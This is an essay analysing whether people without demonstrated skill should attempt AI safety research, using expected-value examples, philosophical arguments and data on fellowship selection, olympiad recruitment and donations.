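Another mistake Parfit identifies is judging an act only by the difference it makes on its own. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither can escape blame by pointing out that the man would have died anyway. We also have to consider what they did together. But Parfit thought that joining the largest effort is sometimes wrong. Suppose that four people can save a hundred trapped miners, and that I could either be one of the four or save ten other people by myself. If someone else will take my place, I should save the ten, because then we save 110 people instead of a hundred. It would be a mistake to credit myself with a quarter of the miners and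 join their rescue because 25 is more than ten.

The 13% figure also depends on the hundred people's chances being independent. Suppose instead that they all use the same approach, which has a 20% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each person has a 10% chance of succeeding, and otherwise they all fail. Each person still has a 2% chance of success, but the chance that nobody succeeds is now 80%. If they divide themselves evenly among ten unrelated approaches with the same odds, that chance falls to about 25%.

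If one solution is enough, sharing an approach reduces the contribution of the last person to join even more. With independent chances, the hundredth person raises the group's chance of success by about 0.27 percentage points. When everyone uses the same approach, the hundredth person makes a difference only if the approach is sound and the other 99 have all failed with it, so the increase is only about 1 in 1.7 million. That person still has a 2% chance of finding a solution, but almost no chance of being the only one who does. If the same person tried an unrelated approach instead, they would raise the group's chance by 1.6 percentage points.

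So unproven people who all learn the subject from the same essays and try the same ideas may add very little, even if there are many of them. But a newcomer can't simply choose a strange idea to avoid the crowd, since strange ideas may be less likely to be sound. Still, in this example the hundredth person would do better with an unrelated approach even if its odds were a thousand times worse.

### When a failed attempt is wasted

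When people say that an unproven person's efforts would probably be wasted, they may mean that the work will bring the problem no nearer a solution. For someone with a 2% chance of success and no other way of contributing, that is 98% likely to be true. They may also mean that the person ought to have done something else, but this doesn't follow, because a good decision can have a bad result. If a householder insures a house for thirty years and it never burns down, few of us would call the premiums wasted, because nobody could have known that there would be no fire. Similarly, if a hundred such people try and two succeed, and nobody could have picked out those two in advance, the other 98 may have been right to try.

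A bad decision doesn't become a good one because it turns out well. Someone who ignores a much better alternative and happens to make a discovery was lucky. A reasonable gamble can also become unreasonable partway through. A researcher who learns in the second year that the approach can't work, but carries on for another three, has wasted those three years, even if starting was sensible.

A failure can also help solve the problem by showing other people what not to try, but how much they learn depends on who failed. Suppose an approach has a 20% chance of being sound and that, if it is sound, a skilled researcher would succeed with it 60% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time. If the skilled researcher fails, the chance that the approach is sound falls to about 9%. If the unskilled one fails, it falls only to about 18%. About nine independent failures by unskilled people would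 provide as much evidence as one by a skilled person. This is a problem for people without demonstrated skill, because the people most likely to fail are also those whose failures others learn least from.

An exception is a failure that comes with a reason others can check. If a beginner finds a short proof that a method can't work, or a repeatable experiment that breaks it, the beginner's ability no longer matters much. To be useful to others, the failure must also be written up and concern an idea they would otherwise have tried. Researchers seldom get much credit for reporting that something did not work, so many useful failures probably go unrecorded.

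### Wanting to be the one who helped

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that wanting to make a difference is not always the same as wanting things to go as well as possible. In one of their examples, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a child in danger of drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. The child would be better off with Abdullah, who is better placed to help, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. Someone makes the same mistake if they take a research post ahead of an abler candidate because they long to have worked on Friendly AI themselves.

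If Jacinta cared about her marginal contribution instead, she would have a reason to stand back, but a problem would remain. In another example, Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town. If it is severe, his help will save six more people, and fourteen will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two more, and one will still die. Jon hopes it is severe, because he would then save more lives. Greaves and colleagues accept that this hope may do no harm, since Jon can't choose how bad the landslide is, but they think it has more to do with personal glory than with concern for the victims. A researcher who felt a little disappointed to hear that someone else had solved alignment would be in a similar position.

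The conflict matters more when people must choose between a safe way of helping and a risky one. Greaves and colleagues report that many people who say they want to do the most good prefer relieving poverty to reducing existential risk, even where reducing existential risk has the higher expected value. These people say they prefer it because they dislike risk. That explanation makes sense only if the risk they dislike is that they personally will make no difference. The number of people who suffer or die is uncertain whatever they do, and a small chance of preventing a catastrophe may make the world's future less risky.

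Suppose that each of 1,000 people can either do one unit of good for certain or take an independent 2% chance of doing 100 units, and that their contributions add up. If everyone plays safe, they do 1,000 units of good. If everyone takes the chance, they do 2,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 200 chance of doing less than 1,000, but about 98% of them will achieve nothing personally. So if each person insists on having helped, the group will almost certainly do less good than if nobody minds who succeeds.

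The desire to make a difference can draw an unproven person into research that someone else would do better, or discourage them from a long shot that is well worth taking. Anyone who would rather donate because their research would probably come to nothing should ask whether donating is better for the world or just more certain to achieve something. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that it is always wrong to want that certainty. They allow that morality may involve more than benevolence, and they consider whether such preferences might make sense for someone who wants a more meaningful life.

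### What a person may refuse to risk

Most of us think that people may care about their own lives as well as the good they do, and Monton's point about only living once is much stronger when applied to their own lives. Wilkinson grants that it seems appropriate for people to care how their own lives actually go, but argues that the state of the world depends on countless choices by many people, whose gains and losses can average out. The hundred researchers can expect about two successes between them, but those successes don't improve the careers of the researchers who fail.

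A year without pay may be an inconvenience for someone with large savings, while someone without savings may lose their home. Two people with the same ability and the same chance of success can therefore reasonably make different choices. Having children to support, or health that would suffer from years of discouraging work, can also justify a different choice.

It is difficult to say how far this goes when the stakes are very high. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that people may give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. Suppose a person may give their own interests 1,000 times as much weight, and attempting research would make their life worse by a tenth. They may then refuse unless the attempt would save, on average, at least 100 more lives than the alternative. When billions of lives are at stake, an estimate can easily reach 100. People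 who think nobody is ever obliged to take up a career they would hate therefore need a stronger principle than extra weight, such as a limit on what morality can demand of one person, however much is at stake.

Other people can take on some of the risk. If a funder pays a hundred unproven researchers for a year, whether or not they succeed, none of them loses a livelihood by failing, but the funder can't give back the year they spent.

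## Testing ability in stages before committing

The calculations so far have mostly compared committing an unproven person to research with having them take the best alternative. The person could also try the work for a short time and then decide, which makes sense if a trial finds enough of the few who have the skill to justify the time and resources it takes.

A trial's worth depends on its value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice it could affect. If someone would start a doctorate however badly a summer project went, they gain nothing from the project as a test, although it may teach them something.

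### A trial that costs 0.3 units

The person in the earlier example has a 2% chance of contributing 100 units, an 18% chance of contributing 3 and an 80% chance of contributing nothing. Committing to research at once was worth 2.54 units, compared with 3 for the alternative. Suppose a trial uses up 0.3 units of value and passes 80% of people in the top group, 50% of those in the middle group and 10% of the rest.

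Of 1,000 such people, 20 are in the top group, and 16 of them pass. So do 90 of the 180 people in the middle group and 80 of the other 800. That makes 186 passes (about 19%), and 16 of the 186, or about 9%, belong to the top group. Someone who passes can expect to contribute

(16 × 100 + 90 × 3 + 80 × 0) ÷ 186 ≈ 10 units,

so they should continue. Someone who fails can expect to contribute only about 0.8 units and should take the alternative. The whole plan is worth

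0.186 × 10.05 + 0.814 × 3 − 0.3 ≈ 4.0,

which is better than either of the original choices. It would still beat the alternative if the trial cost anything up to 1.3 units.

Of the people who pass the trial, 43% will contribute nothing. But for someone who can take the trial first, a 0.7% chance of making the large contribution is enough to make trying worthwhile, compared with about 2.5% for someone who commits at once. If the chance is one in 1,000, even someone who passes can expect to contribute only about 2 units. They should take the alternative whatever the result, so taking the trial would just lose them 0.3 units.

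The same is true of a trial that doesn't separate strong candidates from weak ones. If half of every group passes, a pass doesn't change the person's chances. They should still take the alternative, and they end up with 2.7 units instead of 3. If they trust the trial and continue after a pass, they end up with about 2.5. A trial that everyone fails is as useless as one that everyone passes.

Someone who fails may want a second trial. If its errors are independent of the first's, it is worth about 0.12 units to them, which is less than the 0.3 they would give up to take it. Another application that takes an afternoon may therefore be worthwhile even when another six months of work is not. Someone who passes doesn't need a second trial of the same kind, because even if they failed it, they could expect to contribute about 3.8 units and so would carry on.

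### What to attempt, and for how long

In a good trial, a person finishes a small piece of research and shows it to someone competent who has no reason to be kind. Courses are useful preparation, but some people who absorb difficult material easily don't know how to approach a question nobody has written about. Finishing matters because several of Shockley's eight factors, such as deciding when to stop and write up, are tested only near the end. The outside judge matters because people estimate their own ability badly. Now that AI systems can write a convincing paper, the judge should also ask the person why they chose the question and what would have changed their mind.

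SPAR is a part-time online programme that matches newcomers with mentors. Its *Advice for applying* suggests that technical applicants work through a course called ARENA and then do some independent research. It calls reproducing a published paper a solid start.

Advice on how long to spend varies widely. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who chooses his own trainees, has asked applicants to spend up to about twenty hours on a small research problem and write up what they find. The advice in earlier sections gives longer periods, from DeepMind's few hundred hours for reproducing a paper, to tlevin's few months, to the one to two years that some researchers thought realistic.

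These periods differ partly because they test different abilities. In twenty hours, a person can show that they can pose a clear question, run an experiment and notice when a result is doubtful. Someone who reproduces a paper shows engineering skill, but somebody else has already chosen the problem. Showing that one can choose good problems without help probably takes a year or more.

It makes sense to start with the shortest test, because even a crude test can be worth a lot if it uses few resources. Suppose a twenty-hour project uses resources worth 0.01 units, and 60% of the top group, 40% of the middle group and 20% of the rest pass it. Continuing only after a pass is then worth about 3.7 units. The longer trial is worth 4.0 units but uses thirty times the resources.

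The person should also decide beforehand what will count as failure and how they will respond to it. They might resolve to have a written result by the end of March, show it to two researchers who don't know them, and take the other job if neither thinks it promising. Without a rule like this, they could easily keep going until something turns out well. Someone in the lowest group has only a 10% chance of passing the longer trial, but is more likely than not to pass at least one of seven such trials.

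A programme can require newcomers to pass one stage before starting the next. MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers work with established AI safety researchers for ten to twelve weeks, lets some of them stay for a longer extension. In spring 2024, it considered mentors' endorsements, whether applicants had secured independent funding, and their research plans, which former fellows and contractors judged. Of the 50 who applied, 36 continued.

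### Aaronson and Yudkowsky on hopeless problems

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about AGI researchers, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended working on problems one will almost certainly not solve. At twelve, he had tried to write a program that would pass for a person in conversation and obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He hadn't really expected to succeed, but he learned something about processing text and designing user interfaces, and he thought that was worth a day's work.

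For similar reasons, he thought that budding computer scientists should probably spend a few days on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They would have practically no chance of answering it, but they would get a feeling for why it is hard. He suggested that the AGI researchers Yudkowsky had met might also succeed at something, even if they missed their stated goal.

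Yudkowsky replied that learning and accomplishing something are different aims with different standards. He said that you can learn something by taking apart an alarm clock, but that people who want to learn should get a textbook and try problems that are difficult but not too difficult. In his view, people who set out to accomplish something should not excuse likely failure with "I'll learn something even if I fail". Another reader objected that many very smart people learn more by failing at hard problems than by practising on easy ones.

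A third aim of a trial is to find out whether to go on. P versus NP would be a terrible trial for this, because everybody fails. Yudkowsky's warning also applies here, since a trial can't show someone that they should stop if they count whatever they learned as a success. But Aaronson's few days could be well spent beforehand, because a person who has felt where the difficulty lies is better able to pick a smaller problem that they have some chance of finishing.

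### Training programmes

Many people now make their first serious attempt in a programme where a mentor helps choose the problem and sees the work, but places are scarce. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 (5.7%) received offers. Automated screening and scoring removed about two-thirds of the unsuccessful applicants before mentors reviewed them.

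SPAR is easier to enter, and its *Research program for AI risks* says that many participants have no research experience. In autumn 2025 SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Those who applied to more projects had more chances, but they may also have been more serious candidates. Competition has increased since then. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. If each application came from a different person, roughly one in ten will get a place.

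MATS says that its 446 fellows have co-written more than 150 papers, and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. It had earlier reported the same percentage for alumni who graduated before 2025, who had had more time to find such work.

Anthropic runs a four-month programme in which fellows do experimental research under its staff. When it announced the programme, it wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. In a notice with an application deadline in January 2026, Anthropic said over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time job offers. More recently, it has said over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts have joined the company. The newer figures may be lower only because some people turn down offers and recent fellows have had less time to publish.

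Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time posts at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, a count it calls conservative. OpenAI (2026) expects each member of its new Safety Fellowship to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so it has no results yet.

### What would have happened anyway

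None of these figures has a comparison group. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen, and many of those it accepts might have found work in AI safety without it. If 80% of fellows now work in the field and 70% would have done so anyway, the programme changed the careers of about one in ten. If only 20% would have done so anyway, it changed the careers of six in ten.

One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without the programme. But alumni can only guess at what they would otherwise have done, and MATS warns that successful people were probably over-represented among the 123 alumni who answered its 2025 survey. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. If a résumé or reference gets someone a post, the programme may partly affect who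 gets hired without adding much to the research that gets done.

*Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of where former fellows work, does not show how many stay in the field after one, two or three years. A better study would also follow the people who just missed a place. In summer 2026 MATS put 63 people on its waiting list. MATS could compare the careers of those who never got in with those of the lowest-ranked people it admitted. If the two groups were doing equally well after two years, the programme would have made little difference to people near the cutoff.

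The outcomes of people who were turned away matter even more to the argument about unproven people, because we can't tell how well a trial detects skill without also knowing how many of the people it rejects have it.

### Whether selectors' ratings predicted later work

The most detailed evidence on selection comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of analyses that appears to be partly machine-written. Some of its summaries conflict with its tables, so the tables are safer to rely on.

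MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that in three successive cohorts, successful applicants outscored unsuccessful ones on a coding test in 70–78% of possible pairs. But among the fellows who were accepted, scores barely predicted how mentors would rate them once they started work, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

MATS recommends giving the coding test less weight or dropping it. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because mentors rated only the people who got in. Anyone admitted with a low coding score probably had some other strength, which would hide part of any real connection between coding and performance. Choosing from a narrow range of scores also weakens the correlation. If test scores and performance both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.4 among all applicants, the correlation among the top 6% of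 scorers would be about 0.16.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores. These measures accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The analysis covered only 55 to 67 people per cohort, so some of this is probably due to chance. With 55 people, nine measures unrelated to the ratings would on average appear to explain about 17% of the variation.

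In the two most recent cohorts covered by MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records best predicted which fellows published after the programme. This supports the argument's emphasis on demonstrated skill, but it doesn't help people who haven't yet had a chance to demonstrate any. These samples were also small, and fellows who arrive with a nearly finished paper have a head start.

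Even judgments made during the programme often disagree. Fellows write a research plan, which reviewers grade. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between those grades and mentors' ratings was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts, and the grades were almost unrelated to later publications. Either reviewers and mentors value different things or their judgments are very noisy. Either way, a newcomer has good reason to seek more than one opinion.

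The same difficulty arises outside AI safety. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American programmes that train people to be both doctors and researchers. No measure from the applications predicted students' performance or how much research they did later, even when they compared the top and bottom fifths. But that study, too, could follow only people the programmes had admitted.

### What a trial costs the person who takes it

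Most applicants to selective programmes are rejected, and a rejection is weaker evidence of inability than it feels. If an able applicant has a 30% chance of a place and anyone else has a 5% chance, one rejection reduces a person's odds of being able by only about a quarter. Ten rejections would reduce the odds to about a twentieth of their original value if the selectors judged independently, but by much less if they all disliked the same thing about the résumé.

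A commenter on *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* had been turned down for every advertised AI safety fellowship or scholarship for at least five years. They were also advising major technology organisations on AI safety, and politicians had cited their work in parliament twice in the previous year. Such cases may become more common as competition grows. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* shows applicants rising from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that the difference between acceptance and rejection can be small. MATS finds that people who apply again do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them get through the early stages. Repeat applicants may have improved, or weaker candidates may have stopped applying.

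Mistaken rejections also greatly reduce the value of a trial. In the worked example, the trial turns away four of the twenty people in the top group and passes eighty who will contribute nothing. The four mistaken rejections reduce the trial's value by 0.39 units per person tested, and the eighty mistaken passes reduce it by 0.24. A programme with a fixed number of places can't correct this by passing more people, but a person judging their own trial can set the pass mark a little lower.

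Being judged repeatedly is also a strain. In *Rejection thread stories and tips*, someone who had worked at an effective altruist organisation for about five years calls a first-round rejection without feedback "a real confidence blow". Another contributor found several rejections painful but later saw them as part of a good path, as we would expect from someone for whom things later went well. Success at one stage can also raise false hopes about the next. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* is by someone who had completed a highly selective fellowship for school pupils and expected to move on fairly easily, but found it much harder.

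The loss of income depends on the programme. The autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS lasts ten weeks and pays $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. An engineer who earns $150,000 a year would give up about $29,000 in salary and receive about $11,500. Anthropic's programme pays American fellows $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year, so many of them would lose no income. SPAR is part-time, so most people can keep their jobs.

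People can give up far more during unpaid preparation than during the programme itself. Kairos reports that many more people are making very risky moves into AI safety, such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to study full time. They are taking the largest risk before they have any evidence from a trial. Someone who first spends twenty hours on a small problem while keeping their job may learn enough to avoid that risk, or to take it with better odds.

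### How much time is left

The value of a trial also depends on how long a person can use what they learn, and forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. These are forecasts of different events, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its experts are underestimating progress.

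Suppose, as a simplification, that a person's research counts only until the forecast date. For someone starting at the end of September 2026, a six-month trial would take about a fifth of the time left on the short forecast, as would a five-year doctorate on the long forecast. On the short forecast, the doctorate would end almost three years too late.

We can include this in the example by reducing the value of research in proportion to the time spent learning, while keeping the alternative at its full value. The trial is then still worth taking if learning takes less than about 54% of the time left. That allows about fourteen months of learning on the short forecast and more than twelve years on the long one. Someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely, with as much at stake in either case, could just about justify two years of learning. They would have little time left to contribute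 if the short forecast was right, but more than twenty years if the long one was.

Kairos once worried that training people early in their careers would produce useful work too late. It estimated that its best participants needed one to three years, but it now thinks the most promising need about five to nine months. Even on the short forecast, that would leave them most of the time to do useful work. However, the new estimate covers roughly the top tenth of SPAR's participants, and Kairos gives none for an average beginner. It thinks the estimate changed mainly because people feel more urgency about moving into direct work.

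Short forecasts make a mistaken rejection more serious too. On the long forecast, an able person whom one programme turns away can do another project and apply again next year, or several years later. On the short forecast, they may have time for only two or three more attempts, and each takes time they could have spent on something else.

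## Helping by finding or supporting others

The other main reply to the argument against unproven people is that someone who fails a trial may know, or be able to find, a person who would pass it. Helping in this way doesn't require any research ability.

Suppose someone introduces 50 people to the alignment problem. If 2% of them could make a contribution worth 100 units, as in the earlier example, the group should include one such person. If an introduction leads one in ten such people to take up the work, the introducer adds 0.1 top contributors on average, or 10 units. That is about four times the 2.54 units they could expect from attempting the research. They can probably make these introductions in the evenings, without giving up the work they would otherwise do.

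The estimate of 10 units falls quickly under less generous assumptions. Many able people who take up the work after a conversation would have done so anyway. If that is true of eight in ten, the introducer adds only 2 units, plus 0.4 units if those eight in ten each gain one year in a twenty-year career by starting sooner. If the introducer also chooses badly, so that only 0.2% of the group could be top contributors, the total falls from 2.4 units to 0.24.

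This leaves out the other 49 people. If the introduction leads one in ten of all 50 to change course, that is five people. Each gives up an alternative worth 3 units and can expect to contribute 2.54, so the introducer does about 2.3 units of harm. But if all five first take the trial from the earlier example, and only those who pass continue, the introducer does about 5 units of good. So introducing people at random helps only if something later screens out those who lack the ability.

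### Recognising skill one lacks

An introducer of modest ability can still choose usefully, even if Yudkowsky is right in his guess that people have trouble distinguishing levels of ability above their own. Suppose an introducer can pick out the 20% of people who would contribute something, but can't tell the top 2% from the other 18%. One in ten of the people they choose will belong to the top group, so 50 introductions will reach five of them, and the expected value rises from 10 units to 50. Mistaking confidence for ability would do much more harm than failing to tell good people from outstanding ones.

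Introducers can also rely on public results. Someone who can't follow a proof can still see that mathematicians have accepted it. On the earlier test, 90% of able people pass and so do 5% of the rest. If 2% of those who take it are top contributors, about 27% of those who pass will be top contributors, and someone who introduces 50 of those who pass will introduce about 13 top contributors.

However, everyone else can see the same results, so a prizewinner already hears from universities, banks and AI companies. One more introduction may make little difference. Still, an introducer who reaches 13 top contributors needs to change the career path of only about one in 130 to match the original 10 units.

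Some people who introduce potential researchers know of ability that no public result shows. For example, a schoolteacher may notice a pupil who solves problems the teacher can't. The teacher may not know how good the pupil is, but can send the pupil to someone who can judge.

### Olympiad winners

Yudkowsky wanted to recruit people based on their public results. In 2009 a reader asked why the Singularity Institute looked for talent among the amateurs on LessWrong instead of at Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American military's research agency. He replied that those places were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted a very small group drawn from the international mathematics and programming olympiads, other young stars, and older stars with experience. He thought the professional skills he needed didn't exist, so he looked for proof of talent and of the ability to learn quickly.

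A former programming olympiad contestant, by then a doctoral student, doubted that the contests were such a good filter. They had found that skill at small problems didn't necessarily carry over to AI research, which also involved building up a body of work, seeing analogies between theories and predicting which direction would be most fruitful. The contestant had also met deeply brilliant people at Google.

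Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, examined how well olympiad scores predict a career in mathematics. They followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. Contestants, who are teenagers who have not started university, attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule matched their names to records of doctorates, publications and citations, and to lists of Fields medallists and speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where an invitation to speak is a considerable honour.

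Even in this very select group, higher scorers tended to be more successful. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted more success than points on the easy ones. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments, but this figure is imprecise because only about ten contestants won one.

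These results partly answer the former contestant, since skill at timed problems seems to carry over to research in mathematics. But Agarwal and Gaule point out that olympiad problems have known solutions, and that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. Alignment research resembles the contest even less. Only 1% of the contestants went on to speak at the Congress, and about one in 22 of those who took a doctorate in mathematics did. If we treat a speaker as a top contributor, the 2% in the example looks optimistic for people chosen at random.

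Agarwal and Gaule also found that many talented people never reach research. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and about half as likely to get one from a leading department. They had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations. Medallists from these countries were no more likely to hold academic posts in other subjects or visible jobs in industry. Poorer universities and a lack of money may explain the gap. But contestants from low-income countries may also train harder for the olympiad, or use it mainly to get into a good university, in which case the same score would be a weaker sign of research ability.

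Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have published about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. Far more talent probably goes unnoticed before the contest. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. Someone from a rich country was therefore about five times as likely to compete, and ten times as likely to win gold, as someone from a poorer one. The rules exaggerate this gap, because each country can send at most six contestants, whatever its population.

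These contestants are unusually promising for someone making introductions, because their scores are public and fewer institutions are competing for them. However, many may need a place to study and money to live on more than an introduction. Agarwal and Gaule suggest fellowships and more active recruiting by leading universities. Part-time online programmes such as SPAR may also help, since people can take part without moving abroad.

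### Books and conversations

To reach such people, readers in the 2009 discussion suggested that the institute speak at the camps where national teams train, ideally after an introduction from a former team member. Someone also proposed buying from Duke University the names of children who had scored very highly on the SAT at about age twelve.

Later efforts have relied heavily on books. In 2019 an effective altruist fund granted $28,000 to give olympiad winners copies of a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky wrote to teach clear reasoning. A critic complained that the case for the grant lacked evidence and careful analysis. A separate project, initially crowdfunded, has sent the novel to winners of Russian and international olympiads who asked for it.

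The organiser of that project had contact details for 1,500 recipients, including more than 60 medallists from the mathematics and programming olympiads, but no time to use them. The only follow-up had been an email about a fellowship to some recipients who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows. The project later emailed 1,700 olympiad winners to offer them a book on the danger of human extinction from AI, and within days it had sent out 216 copies, about one for every eight people.

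Two former IMO medallists disagreed about the project. One thought olympiad medallists were not an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential researchers. The other had come to AI safety partly through reading it ten years earlier. The organiser said the long-term effects were hard to measure.

Personal conversations may change more minds, but they reach fewer people. In the 2026 discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician reports persuading about 20 friends, colleagues and students that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5%. The mathematician thought this worked because these people already trusted them, and expected that approaching ten times as many acquaintances would be risky and less effective. Changing someone's opinion adds nothing to the introducer's 10 units unless it leads that person to change their work.

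That mathematician mainly hoped to stop colleagues from joining AI companies without considering the danger. Introducing a gifted person to AI can lead them into harmful work. If three in ten of the able people whose careers change end up making AI more powerful, and each does 100 units of harm, the introducer's 10 units fall to 7 − 3 = 4. If half of them do, the total falls to zero.

### Why eminent mathematicians decline

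Some people have proposed paying the most eminent mathematicians to work on the problem. *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment* suggests offers of about $5 million for a year, perhaps to every Fields medallist, and to the best programmers. Yudkowsky doubted that such people would do good alignment work, and he also thought most of them would decline. He said MIRI would gladly pay Terence Tao if Tao wanted to work on the problem, but that advisers always said money could not interest people of that calibre in a problem that bored them. He added that paying university professors had not worked particularly well either.

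In 2022 a forum user who signs as P. published a draft email urging Tao to work on alignment and asked readers for objections. Readers replied that the draft stressed the problem's urgency but gave Tao no reason to trust the sender's judgment, and that he already heard from many cranks who thought he was wasting his time. They also warned that several clumsy approaches might make him less receptive to a good one. They thought an email from another professor, with links to technical arguments, would have a better chance. P. prioritized other targets after hearing that someone better placed would soon contact Tao. By then, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already spoken to Tao about alignment.

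One reader with a background in mathematics doubted that money was so ineffective. Abhinav Kumar, who had helped solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left MIT for a hedge fund, and Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists. We can't tell how much money mattered to any of them. A hedge fund also offers clear problems and quick feedback, which a year's contract to think about alignment lacks.

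Scott Aaronson's case suggests that having a suitable problem matters more than the fee. According to a reader of P.'s draft, Aaronson had said he might take a year's leave to work on alignment for $500,000. In a lecture later in 2022, he explained that a problem's importance had never been enough to make him work on it. He thought that research needed either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because without them he could not tell when he had gone wrong, and alignment had seemed to have neither. By the time of the lecture, researchers could run experiments on language models, and he had agreed to spend a year working on safety at OpenAI.

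People who want to recruit mathematicians may first need to find good questions for them. One mathematician in the discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* had just published more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, drafted by AI systems and arranged in eight research agendas. Others thought that many problems in the field were either too vague or too hard, and that making them precise could remove their connection to AI. Somebody asked whether earlier attempts to attract mathematicians with neat problems had achieved anything, but got no clear answer. Writing good questions may itself take rare skill, so recruiters may have to rely on established researchers for them.

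Jacob Tsimerman, the most eminent recruit to AI safety so far, seems to have persuaded himself to join. He is a number theorist at the University of Toronto who had won two IMO gold medals, and in July 2026 he received a Fields medal and announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports that he had waited for years to see whether AI would become as capable as some researchers claimed, and then watched it solve problems he might have worked on. According to Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026), he had tried and failed to solve an almost 80-year-old geometry problem on which an OpenAI model made a breakthrough in May.

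He also had his own idea of what to work on. He told an interviewer that he wanted testing procedures under which a model can't take certain actions until other conditions hold, though he admitted that this was much easier to say than to do. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* quotes a professor of machine learning who doubted that the move made sense and compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager.

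In September Tsimerman changed his plans and, Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. It is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other subjects, and its first research term begins in January. If mathematicians listen mainly to people they respect, a Fields medallist may be able to recruit colleagues whom strangers could not. The institute may also test outsiders more fairly than any invitation to work alone, since they will have colleagues and time to find a good question.

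### Donations and other jobs

People can also help by supporting researchers rather than finding them. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Jobs that can help with the most important century* lists some options, including protecting AI systems from theft, working in government or politics, and forecasting, which people with a good record can do part-time. Karnofsky advises building skills elsewhere while waiting for a job that fits well, rather than rushing into a mediocre fit. Many of these jobs also require ability, but of a different kind, which a poor mathematician may have.

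An engineer who earns $150,000 and donates a tenth of it could pay one MATS fellow's $11,500 stipend each year. The donation adds a fellow only if no other donor would have paid the stipend and a mentor is available. Donors should also check what their money funds. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) says that donations used to lead to published alignment research but have more recently led to AI policy work and a book. Someone who has given to MIRI since 2012 to fund research would now be supporting mostly different work.

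Recent evidence is mixed on whether money or people are scarcer. One contributor to an effective altruism forum thought that most researchers who feared extinction would say people. But they also argued that if useful researchers are so rare, the field should spend more on finding and training them, and that the programmes that do this may be short of money. Tsimerman's institute fits that description. It started with $10 million from Coefficient Giving and is still looking for other funders, although a Fields medallist founded it. If each theorist cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would fund forty for one year.

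There are many beginners but few mentors, so a donation that frees an experienced researcher to take on trainees may do more than one that pays for another trainee. A good administrator who handles that researcher's paperwork may also do more. Engineers can help in a similar way by building tools that many researchers use.

Policy work may be short of advocates, the people who take proposals to politicians and the public. In 2025 the head of an American advocacy group went through the staff lists of organisations working on AI governance in the United States and counted the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. Some researchers also do a little advocacy, but even allowing for this, there were nearly three researchers for every advocate. He thought that people who are good at advocacy tend to be outgoing and quick to judge what a listener cares about, whereas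 research often attracts people who like to work alone.

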